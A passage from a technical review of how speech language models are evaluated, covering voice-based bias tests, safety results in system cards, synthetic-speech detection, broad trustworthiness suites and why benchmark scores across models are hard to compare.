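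The lack of a significant difference between the two groups of voices is reassuring about average performance but less so about any one accent, because a large loss for one voice in 27 would barely change the group's score. The voices were also synthetic, and in VoiceBench synthetic accents lowered scores less than real ones did, so OpenAI's test may understate the gap that real speakers face.

Right-or-wrong questions also miss a subtler bias, in which the model understands everyone equally well but gives them different advice. A matched-voice test checks for this by playing the model recordings of the same words in two voices and comparing its replies. Since the words are the same, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the voices or from something else about the recordings, such as loudness, which a careful tester holds constant.

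In an invented example, a man's voice and a woman's voice each ask for career advice using the same 200 wordings, and the model recommends either medicine or nursing each time.

| | Woman told "medicine" | Woman told "nursing" |
|---|---|---|
| **Man told "medicine"** | 90 | 30 |
| **Man told "nursing"** | 10 | 70 |

The advice differs in 40 of the 200 pairs, or 20%. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the advice might differ in 16% of pairs even if the tester played the same recording twice. The direction of the differences is more informative. Random variation should split the 40 pairs about evenly, but 30 favour the man. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about once in 450 tests. Overall, the man gets "medicine" 60% of the time and the woman 50%.

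Spoken StereoSet, which Yi-Cheng Lin, Wei-Chih Chen and Hung-yi Lee published in 2024, tests speech models for stereotypes about speakers' sex and age. The model receives a spoken sentence and chooses among three continuations: one that fits a stereotype about the speaker, one that goes against it and one that is irrelevant. An unbiased model should choose the first two equally often. Most of the models came close, and some leaned slightly one way or the other.

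*Listen and Speak Fairly*, another 2024 study by Yi-Cheng Lin and colleagues, measures gender bias in four tasks: translating speech, working out whom a pronoun refers to, continuing a sentence and answering questions. The amount of bias depended on the language and on how it was measured, so a model that looks fair in one task may be biased in another. Much of this bias concerns the words rather than the speaker's voice. A model that translates "the doctor" as a masculine noun, for example, would make the same mistake from a transcript.

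### Fair, or unable to hear?

A model that can't distinguish men's voices from women's will pass any matched-voice test. A cascade will also pass if its recognizer transcribes both voices correctly, because its text model receives identical transcripts. A null result is therefore evidence of fairness only if the model detects the difference between the voices.

This is a serious problem for the 2024 results, when the models discussed earlier could not reliably tell two speakers apart. Open models were still weak in 2026, and in the tests by Peng and colleagues they gained far less from the original voice than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Models that can distinguish voices better have more opportunity to treat people differently because of their voices, so a reassuring result from an older model is weak evidence about them.

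The obvious control is to ask the model about the speaker's sex or age and to count a null result only when it answers better than chance. But a model can fail this check even when it has the information. GPT-4o was trained to refuse or hedge some questions about a speaker, so a refusal wouldn't show that it had failed to detect the speaker's sex or age. A model may also encode information that it can't report, as Gemma-4 12B did with pitch, and that information could still influence its advice. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations is therefore a useful second check, though it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

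### Harmful speech, scored as text

OpenAI's main test of harmful content used spoken versions of its written safety tests. A classifier designed for text graded the transcript of each reply. The share of safe replies fell from 95% in writing to 93% in speech, while the share that did not refuse a harmless request rose from 81% to 82%. OpenAI concludes that the model's training to refuse carried over well from text to audio. The drop in safe replies is small, but it means that unsafe replies rose from about 5% to 7%.

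The Spirit-LM paper also assesses toxic language through transcripts. Transcripts are a practical choice because good classifiers for written abuse already exist and need little computation, and using the same one for text and speech makes the two scores comparable. A transcript is probably enough to evaluate a model that insults people in plain words.

Speech can also be abusive because of how it is said. "Well done, that was very clever" can be praise or contempt, and a transcript may not show that a speaker is mocking someone's accent. This matters especially for the expressive version of Spirit-LM, whose extra tokens control pitch and style. A speech recognizer can also introduce errors by tidying up a garbled insult or, as the previous section described, inventing words where nobody spoke. OpenAI's red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent,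 a fault that a transcript wouldn't show.

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because such material "may be more evocative or harmful" when spoken, but the filter it describes for this checks a transcript of the user's request. A direct test of tone would keep the words the same, vary the delivery and have people rate how hostile each version sounds. Audio models are currently a poor substitute for human raters because their judgments are least reliable when the answer depends on careful listening.

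OpenAI's persuasion tests measured the effect of speech on listeners. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either heard an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a person. The AI clips shifted opinions on hypothetical party preferences 78% as much as the human clips did, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. After a week the effects were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. These results include any effect of the voice itself, which a score based on transcripts leaves out.

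### What changed by 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the models that replaced those behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. The harmful-content test now scores up to eight categories separately and has two versions. One starts from real requests by users who agreed to share their recordings, and the other uses difficult requests that OpenAI generated from its own policies and converted to speech. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses from the larger model and its predecessor.

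| Category | Real requests: old model | GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic requests: old model | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 96 | 97 | 76 | 97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 74 | 97 | 63 | 97 |
| Mental health | 90 | 90 | 57 | 84 |
| Personal data | 96 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| Emotional reliance | 88 | 82 | 72 | 91 |
| Self-harm | 89 | 96 | 72 | 98 |
| Hate | – | – | 87 | 100 |
| Gore | – | – | 61 | 97 |

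In 2024, OpenAI noted that some testers spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together") and said that it would study emotional reliance. Two years later, there is a test for it, with one version using synthetic requests and another using real ones. GPT-Live-1 does much better than its predecessor on the synthetic requests but worse on the real ones, although OpenAI says the decline is not statistically significant. OpenAI suggests that real conversations are harder because they are longer and more ambiguous, and because users persist.

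The improvements elsewhere are probably real, but the table exaggerates them. OpenAI built the tests around cases and topics where the old models did badly, so a new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it failed just as often overall. It is also unclear whether the models in the test with real requests received the users' audio or only transcripts, because OpenAI says that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and evaluates that response.

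The larger change is that the 2026 card has no figures for voice imitation, speaker identification or guessing traits, all of which the 2024 card measured. They appear only among the subjects of red teaming, along with voices that sound like a child's. OpenAI reports that the models complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation "by default", before any extra safeguards. That is a stronger claim than the one from 2024, which relied on a classifier to stop the model, but readers have less evidence to check it against. The card also reports no comparison of the model's behaviour across different voices. I would least like to lose this test, because GPT-Live presumably detects more in a voice than GPT-4o did.

 

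In its March 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind (2026) describes a range of evaluations and red teaming with its internal safety teams, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) is more specific about voices. It lists known faults that include output voices that shift or change gender, and trouble with non-native accents. Both faults bear on fairness. For example, a woman whose translation comes out in a man's voice gets a worse service even if every word is right. OpenAI and Google have since published newer cards, for GPT-Live-1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Audio.

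In 2024, OpenAI allowed only its preset voices, so it made sense for a classifier to check whether the output was in the approved voice. By September 2026, developers could use custom voices, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page offers voices designed from a written description, including accent and age. Once many voices are legitimate, what matters about a copied voice is whether its owner agreed, and no test of the model's output can establish that.

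Google and OpenAI now also watermark speech from their models. Google puts SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, in all audio from its models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported GPT-Live audio has carried the same watermark since the end of July, and the public can check files with a verification tool. This helps to trace speech from these two companies, but not speech from models whose makers don't add a watermark.

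### Detecting synthetic speech

If speech is unmarked, a fake has to be recognized from its sound alone. In 2024, Haibin Wu, Yuan Tseng and Hung-yi Lee introduced CodecFake, a dataset for training and testing software that does this. They passed real recordings through several neural codecs, the kind of compressor that supplies many speech language models with acoustic tokens. The words and the speaker stay the same, so a detector has to find the traces the codec leaves. Detectors trained on the usual older datasets failed to recognize speech from codec-based generators, but training on CodecFake made them much better at it.

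CodecFake therefore tests a defence against misuse. It doesn't score speech language models, and a good result for a detector doesn't make any model safer to release. A detector that learns to recognize codecs could also label real speech as fake, because people may use codecs to compress genuine calls.

A tester can instead test the speech language model itself by asking it to detect machine-made speech. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was worse at this than most of the baseline models. At the related task of recognizing fraudulent calls, it scored 100% on two groups of recordings and 15.79% on a third, while most other models were consistent on that third group. The low figure equals 3 out of 19, so the group may have been very small. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a general voice assistant of that generation to warn people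 about fake callers.

### Two broad suites: AHELM and AudioTrust

Developers choose the tests in their own system cards, which makes it hard to compare one company's model with another's. Two suites from 2025 apply the same tests to many models. AHELM, by Tony Lee and colleagues, is a general comparison that includes some trustworthiness tests, while AudioTrust, by Kai Li and colleagues, covers only trustworthiness.

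| | AHELM | AudioTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Perception, knowledge, reasoning, emotion detection, multilinguality, robustness, bias, fairness, toxicity, safety | Fairness, hallucination, safety, privacy, robustness, authentication |
| Scoring | A standard measure for each task, then the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins | Measures specific to each risk, applied largely by automated judges |

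AHELM and AudioTrust sometimes use the same word for different things. In AHELM, fairness means recognizing speech equally well for different groups of speakers. AudioTrust also examines whether a speaker's apparent characteristics affect the model's decisions, which is closer to a matched-voice test. AHELM's toxicity score measures how well a model recognizes toxic speech by other people, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures for what GPT-4o says. AudioTrust's authentication tests, which have no counterpart in AHELM, check whether an impostor's voice can fool a model that is supposed to verify identity.

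AHELM compared 14 audio models with three cascades. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on five of the ten dimensions, but it recognized speech better for some groups than for others (p = 0.01), while most of the other models showed no such difference. Gemini's result may be due to chance, because if all 17 systems were fair and each took one such test, there would be about a 16% chance of at least one p-value that low. One of the cascades ranked above most of the audio models overall, which suggests that much of the suite, like much of MMAU, depends more on words than on voices.

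AudioTrust found weaknesses in both open and commercial models when the audio involved high-risk situations. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the same six dimensions to organize the wider literature and concludes that research on attacking these models through audio is far more mature than research on defending them.

AHELM's bias test, PARADE, has the difficulty described above. The model is given a recording of a sentence that people in two different occupations, such as a programmer and a typist, might equally well say, and must identify the speaker's occupation. The correct answer is that the recording doesn't make this clear. A model can get full marks whether it detects that the speaker is a woman and avoids the stereotype or doesn't detect her gender at all.

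## Why scores of different models are hard to compare

Few of the tests in the previous sections work on every kind of speech language model (SLM). The table shows which kinds each test works on and what it needs from the model. "Yes" assumes that the model follows any instructions the test gives.

| Test | Pure speech model | Speech-and-text model | Speech-aware text model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
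| Paired likelihood tests (sWUGGY, sBLIMP, StoryCloze, SALMon) | Yes, if it predicts tokens | Yes | No | Probabilities of audio tokens |
| StoryCloze with a spoken opening and written endings | No | Yes | Yes | Probabilities of text tokens |
| Continuing a recording | Yes | Yes | In writing only | Output, and control of the temperature |
| Spoken questions (VoiceBench) | In principle, but it rarely answers | Yes | Yes | Replies |
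| Written questions about a recording (MMAU, Dynamic-SUPERB, most hallucination tests) | No | Yes | Yes | Replies |
| Manner of the reply (S2S-Arena) | Rarely | Yes | No | Spoken replies |
| Turn-taking (Full-Duplex-Bench) | Only if built for dialogue, like dGSLM | Yes | No | A live audio connection |
| Matched-voice tests | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Replies, and ideally internal activations |

GSLM2, a pure speech model, and Qwen2-Audio, a speech-aware text model, therefore share hardly any tests. Even when two models can be evaluated on the same test, their scores also depend on choices that have little to do with ability.

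### What text benchmarks can take for granted

Two text models can receive exactly the same string, whatever their tokenizers, but speech has no such shared form. To turn a written test into a spoken one, a tester has to choose a voice and a synthesizer. Each model then converts the recording into tokens, and different models' tokens keep different parts of the sound.

Scoring text also takes little effort and is often exact, since a program can compare a letter or a number with the right answer. A spoken answer has to pass through a speech recognizer first, which can introduce errors.

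Finally, a speaking model produces words, a voice and timing at once, and these can differ in quality, whereas a text model produces only text. For example, FlexiSLM has an adjustable frame rate, and Li and colleagues scored the same weights at several settings. The first two score columns are averages over eight question-answering tests.

| Frames per second, in and out | Written answers | Spoken answers | Words wrong when transcribing clear speech |
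|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 1.98% |
| 6.25 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 2.55% |
| 5 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 3.34% |
| 4 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 4.47% |

FlexiSLM's written answers score about 5 points lower at its lowest setting than at its highest, and its spoken answers score almost 11 points lower. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 66.7 in writing and 63.3 in speech. FlexiSLM beats it on both at 6.25 frames but falls behind it in speech at 5. Halving the output rate roughly halves the time FlexiSLM takes to produce a response, so developers have a reason to use the lower settings. A model's name and size are therefore not enough to tell which system produced a score.

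### The choice of tokens

Perplexity can't rank models with different tokenizers, as the first section explained, but the choice of tokens also affects scores on tests designed to avoid this problem. Lakhotia and colleagues varied the encoder and the number of distinct tokens but kept the design of the language model and synthesizer the same. They measured how many speech sounds a recognizer got wrong in rebuilt LibriSpeech recordings, and how often the language model gave a real word a higher probability than an invented one in sWUGGY.

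| Encoder and measure | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT: sounds wrong | 16.7% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| HuBERT: real word preferred | 67.1% | 68.7% | 63.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0: sounds wrong | 33.7% | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0: real word preferred | 48.1% | 49.8% | 55.3% |

No single number of tokens is neutral for every encoder. With HuBERT, a set of 200 tokens gave the most intelligible speech but the worst word recognition, while with wav2vec 2.0 it was best for both. Lakhotia and colleagues suggest that a larger set may record phonetic details that don't matter for telling words apart. HuBERT leads wav2vec 2.0 in word recognition by 19 points with 100 tokens but by only 8 with 200.

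In models that answer questions, changing the encoder can also improve one ability while weakening another. In a set of smaller training runs, Li and colleagues replaced FlexiSLM's encoder with one from a Qwen speech recognizer. The change cut the word error rate on the harder LibriSpeech recordings from 7.2% to 4.4%, but it also lowered the average question-answering score from 68.7 to 65.9 for written answers and from 63.0 to 59.8 for spoken ones. A low transcription error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will answer questions well.

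Two models that predict the same tokens may still not have comparable losses if their inputs differ. Chou and colleagues trained versions of Flow-SLM to predict the next token from the first codebook of Mimi, the codec in Moshi. One version received the previous tokens as input, while another received the more detailed vectors that Mimi computes before it rounds them to tokens.

| Input | Loss on held-out speech | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
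|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.44 | 69.3 | 55.7 |
| Vectors | 2.28 | 63.7 | 52.4 |

The version with vectors predicted the next token much better but scored lower on tests of words and grammar. Chou and colleagues think it exploited the continuity of sound, since the fine detail of one moment reveals much about the next. This qualifies Cuervo and Marxer's finding that loss closely tracks grammar and story scores. Their models differed in size and amount of training, but all received the same kind of input.

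### The choice of scoring rule

A paired test needs a single number for each recording, and the example of "brick" and "blick" showed that a total and an average can give different results. For models with several streams of tokens, researchers must also choose which streams to score and how to combine the scores. Higuchi and colleagues average the scores of GSLM2's six streams. They also scored some streams separately, using the 300-million-parameter model trained on 6,000 hours.

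| Streams scored | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 76.3 | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Encoder layer 7 only | 72.8 | 65.2 | 77.2 |
| Encoder layer 9 only | 71.5 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Encoder layer 10 only | 70.1 | 62.8 | 77.2 |

Combining the streams raises the sWUGGY score by 3.5 points over the best single stream but doesn't improve the Topic StoryCloze score. The sWUGGY gain seems to come from the different information in the layers, not just from averaging six scores, which could help by partly cancelling out random errors. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by training a version with six copies of the layer 7 tokens. It scored 73.7% on sWUGGY, about the same as an ordinary single-stream model (73.9%).

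The part of GSLM2 that generates speech scores much lower on these tests than the other part. This may be partly because it predicts the six tokens of each step in order, with each prediction depending on the ones before. The ordering can't fully explain the gap, because for layer 10, the first token in the order, both parts of the network have the same information, yet the generating part scores 57.2% on sWUGGY and the other part 70.1%.

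Some models don't provide probabilities for all of their output, so likelihood tests can score only part of it. Flow-SLM's SALMon results, for example, cover only its first-codebook tokens, and Chou and colleagues warn that these results may not fully reflect what the model can do with sound. The listening study described earlier supports this, since listeners rated Flow-SLM's continuations about as highly as Llama-Mimi's despite Flow-SLM's lower likelihood score. A closer comparison would score Llama-Mimi on its first codebook alone.

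### One architecture, three kinds of training

Published tables often compare models trained only on speech with models also trained on text. These models usually differ in tokenizer, size and data as well, so the effect of text is hard to isolate. Moshi is an exception because results exist for three versions, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on 7 million hours of speech. Higuchi and colleagues list the results as follows.

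| Training | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Speech only, starting from a text model | 74.3 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| Speech and text, starting from a text model | 72.6 | 58.8 | 83.0 | 60.8 |

Text seems to help with stories and slightly hurt word recognition. The 3.9-point gain on Spoken StoryCloze is larger than the roughly 3.2 points that could easily arise by chance with 1,871 stories, but the 2.1-point gain on the Topic version is smaller than the corresponding margin of about 2.5 points. The 2.2-point loss on sWUGGY is well outside the sampling error because that test has tens of thousands of pairs.

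None of the scores changes by more than four points, but models in the same training category can differ by far more. Among models trained on both speech and text, sWUGGY scores range from 65.4% to 77.9%. Training on text explains little of that range, at least if it affects other models as it affects Moshi. Text training may still greatly reduce the training a model needs, since Hassid and colleagues found that TWIST learned faster and from less data when it started from a text model.

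How a model is scored can affect its results more than how it was trained. Under its usual scoring, the 300-million-parameter GSLM2 beats the speech-only Moshi on sWUGGY (76.3% to 74.8%) and sBLIMP (67.2% to 59.9%). If the scores come from the part that generates speech instead, GSLM2 does worse than Moshi on both tests.

Adding training data that doesn't resemble a test can lower a model's score on it. Chou and colleagues added 20,000 hours of other speech to Flow-SLM's 45,000 hours of audiobooks. The model's sBLIMP score rose from 60.0% to 60.9%, but its sWUGGY score fell from 69.8% to 65.7%. They suggest that the added speech made the training data less like the test, since half of sWUGGY's real words come from a collection of audiobooks.

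Comparison tables can also lose or change details when researchers copy results from one paper to another:

- Chou and colleagues list a single Moshi, with 74.3% on sWUGGY and 58.9% on sBLIMP. These are the scores of the version that started from a text model, but their table doesn't mention the other two.
- Higuchi and colleagues give Flow-SLM 7 billion parameters, while Flow-SLM's own paper reports the same scores for a model with 1 billion.
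- They list GSLM at 54.2% on sBLIMP, whereas Lakhotia and colleagues reported 57.1% for their best version. The number may come from a different version or a later rerun.
- They list Align-SLM with 4,000 hours of speech. It started from TWIST, which the same table lists with 150,000 hours.

### When a model hides its probabilities

Commercial voice models generally don't expose the probabilities of the audio they receive, and speech-aware text models don't compute any. To test both kinds, Higuchi and colleagues played each pair of recordings as options A and B and asked the model which was better. For sWUGGY, they asked for the one that "sounds more like a real English word". They presented each pair in both orders and counted unusable replies as wrong.

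| Model | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze | Spoken StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 83.5 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.2 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.7 | 80.8 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 84.0 | 81.5 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 43.8 | 71.2 | 97.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4, 4B | 72.6 | 67.7 | 88.6 | 80.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 75.8 | 64.9 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
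| GSLM2, 6.5B, scored by likelihood | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |

A forced-choice test differs from a likelihood test, although both use the same recordings. In a likelihood test, the model processes each recording separately, with no instruction about what is being tested. In a forced-choice test, it receives both recordings and an instruction naming the quality to judge, and it can use everything it learned from text. It also has to keep track of which recording is which and reply with a single letter.

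The extra demands probably explain some of the odd results. The larger Gemma scored 43.8% on sWUGGY, 29 points below the smaller one. A model that always chose the first recording would get 50%, because each pair appears in both orders. The larger Gemma must therefore have given unusable replies or chosen the invented words more often than the real ones. If its usable replies were only as accurate as guessing, about one reply in eight must have been unusable. Neither problem would mean that the larger model has learned fewer words than the smaller one.

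Forced choice also makes it harder to compare models with humans. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 99.6% on Spoken StoryCloze using forced choice, while the human score of 79.9% comes from separate ratings, a harder procedure. The 20-point gap therefore overstates the model's advantage. The best models' training data may also have included the original written stories.

A compromise is possible when the weights are available. *SSR* (2024), a paper on connecting speech to text models, uses a version of StoryCloze with a spoken opening and two written endings. The tester compares the probabilities of the endings, which any model that predicts text can provide. This format requires a shared opening, so it can't be applied to sWUGGY, where each item is a single spoken word. It also doesn't test whether the model can distinguish the endings in speech. Running the different formats on one model that supports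 them all would show how much their scores differ.

### Changing the recognizer, the judge or the toolkit

Two papers can report very different numbers for the same measure and the same model. For speaker similarity, Chou and colleagues report 0.66 for real continuations and 0.09 for TWIST, whereas Park and colleagues, with a different set-up, report 0.84 and 0.41. Both sets of results show that TWIST loses the speaker's voice. Flow-SLM's best score, 0.45, is five times TWIST's score in the same paper, but comparing it with Park and colleagues' numbers would suggest that Flow-SLM does little better than TWIST.

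Perplexity also varies between papers for the same model. Chou and colleagues measured 98.6 for the 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST, while Lin and colleagues measured 114.9 in *Align-SLM*. Scoring methods can differ even on the same benchmark. VoiceBench originally checked whether replies to harmful requests contained refusal phrases, but the toolkit that Li and colleagues used has GPT-5.5 grade the replies on a five-point scale.

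Peng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SURE-EVAL*, propose attaching two sets of conditions to every score:

$$C_{\text{exec}} = \langle M, R, H, Q, \Pi \rangle, \qquad C_{\text{score}} = \langle D, O, K, E \rangle$$

The first set describes how the model ran. M is the exact version of the model, R the software, H the hardware, Q the numerical precision and Π the settings for generating output, such as the temperature and what happens after a failed attempt. The second set describes how the tester scored the output. D is the dataset, O the rule for extracting an answer, K the rule for normalizing text and E the program that computes the score. Normalization determines, for example, whether "$25" matches "twenty-five dollars". Two scores are directly comparable only if the relevant conditions are the same or belong to a class declared compatible in advance.

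To see how much these conditions matter, the team reran three speech synthesizers on the same public test and compared the results with the published ones. The score is the percentage of English words or Chinese characters that a speech recognizer gets wrong.

| System | English: published | English: rerun | Chinese: published | Chinese: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 1.83 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
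| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| dots.tts | 1.34 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

The three systems rank in the same order in every column, but the English error rate of F5-TTS fell by more than a quarter in the rerun. A new system with an error rate of 1.5% would beat the published F5-TTS score but not the rerun score. Several conditions changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the drop.

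Rankings were less stable when the team changed the network that measures speaker similarity. These are the English scores of four systems, measured with three such networks.

| System | WavLM | ECAPA-TDNN | ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots.tts | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| VoxCPM2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| IndexTTS2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| F5-TTS | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

F5-TTS ranks last when scored with WavLM, tied for first with ECAPA-TDNN as the scorer, and second with ERes2Net. The experiments cover speech recognizers and synthesizers rather than conversational models, but tests of speaking SLMs use the same kinds of network.

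A comparison can be unfair even when every model is tested under the same protocol. MOSS-Transcribe got 1.5% of the words wrong on clear English speech and 80% of the characters wrong on a Chinese test. Peng and colleagues don't choose a more favourable language setting for individual models, so the high Chinese error rate may reflect the setting, weak support for Chinese, or both.

Getting a published model to run can be difficult. In one test, a coding agent tried to install 18 public speech systems. Without special guidance, it got 12 working on the first attempt. With a structured procedure for installing and checking the software, it got all 18 working.

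Even when a model's weights are public, outsiders need its training data to separate the effect of the design from the effect of the data, or to check whether the training set contains test questions. Few developers release that data. Li and colleagues released a reproduced version of FlexiSLM's training data along with its code and weights. GSLM2's code and weights are public, as are the audiobooks used to train its smaller models, so other researchers can repeat those runs. They can't repeat the largest run, because its 6 million hours of conversation include recordings licensed from two commercial suppliers.

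### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Higuchi and colleagues compared GSLM2 with a matched text topline, which is a fairer comparison than most. The table shows how far the two are matched at 60,000 hours.

| Condition | Held fixed | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | The same audiobooks | GSLM2's encoder also learned from 960 hours of LibriSpeech |
| Size | 1.23 billion parameters each | – |
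| Design | The same type of transformer | GSLM2 has extra parts for its six streams |
| Computation | – | GSLM2 used about six times as much in training |
| Test items | The same words, sentences and stories | GSLM2 hears a synthetic voice; the topline reads text |
| Scoring of pairs | Average log-probability on most tests | The topline uses the total on sWUGGY |
| Repetition in continuations | Matched to real speech | Temperatures of 1.59 for GSLM2 and 1.20 for the topline |

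The gap in computation matters because the topline might have improved with more training, and because extra computation could explain why GSLM2 beats simpler speech models. Higuchi and colleagues tested the second possibility by using larger batches to train a single-stream model with as much computation as GSLM2. Its sWUGGY score fell from 73.9% to 73.3% and its Topic StoryCloze score rose from 74.7% to 75.1%, both still well below GSLM2's 76.3% and 78.9%. Computation alone therefore doesn't explain GSLM2's lead over the single-stream model, but the experiment doesn't show how much the topline would improve with more training.

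For the conversational recordings, the toplines had to be trained on text from a speech recognizer, and errors in that text could have lowered their scores. To check this, Higuchi and colleagues also compared toplines trained on accurate and automatic transcripts of 6,000 hours of audiobooks. The topline trained on automatic transcripts scored slightly higher on sWUGGY (81.2% versus 79.5%) and about the same on sBLIMP and Topic StoryCloze. Conversation is harder to transcribe than audiobooks, so this result may not fully apply to the conversational recordings.

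Comparing continuations requires a further control, because each speech model turns tokens back into sound in its own way. Higuchi and colleagues passed real recordings through each model's tokens and synthesizer, transcribed the results and had the text judge grade them. The recordings scored 4.53 with GSLM2 and 4.41 with the single-stream model that uses the newer tokens, a difference of 0.12 points. At 60,000 hours, GSLM2's own continuations beat that model's by 0.16 points, so part of GSLM2's lead may come from its synthesizer. Any comparison of speaking models should report the score of real speech passed through each system in this way.

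Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Higuchi and colleagues trained the newer encoder eight times from different random starting points, and trained a small language model on the tokens from each. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on sWUGGY and sBLIMP and 1.3 on Topic StoryCloze, so two runs of the same recipe could differ by three points. When tuning their models, the team also gave every story ten false endings instead of one, because scores with a single false ending varied too much between runs. The public test has one false ending per story. Many published rankings depend on gaps of a point or two between models that their developers may have trained only once.
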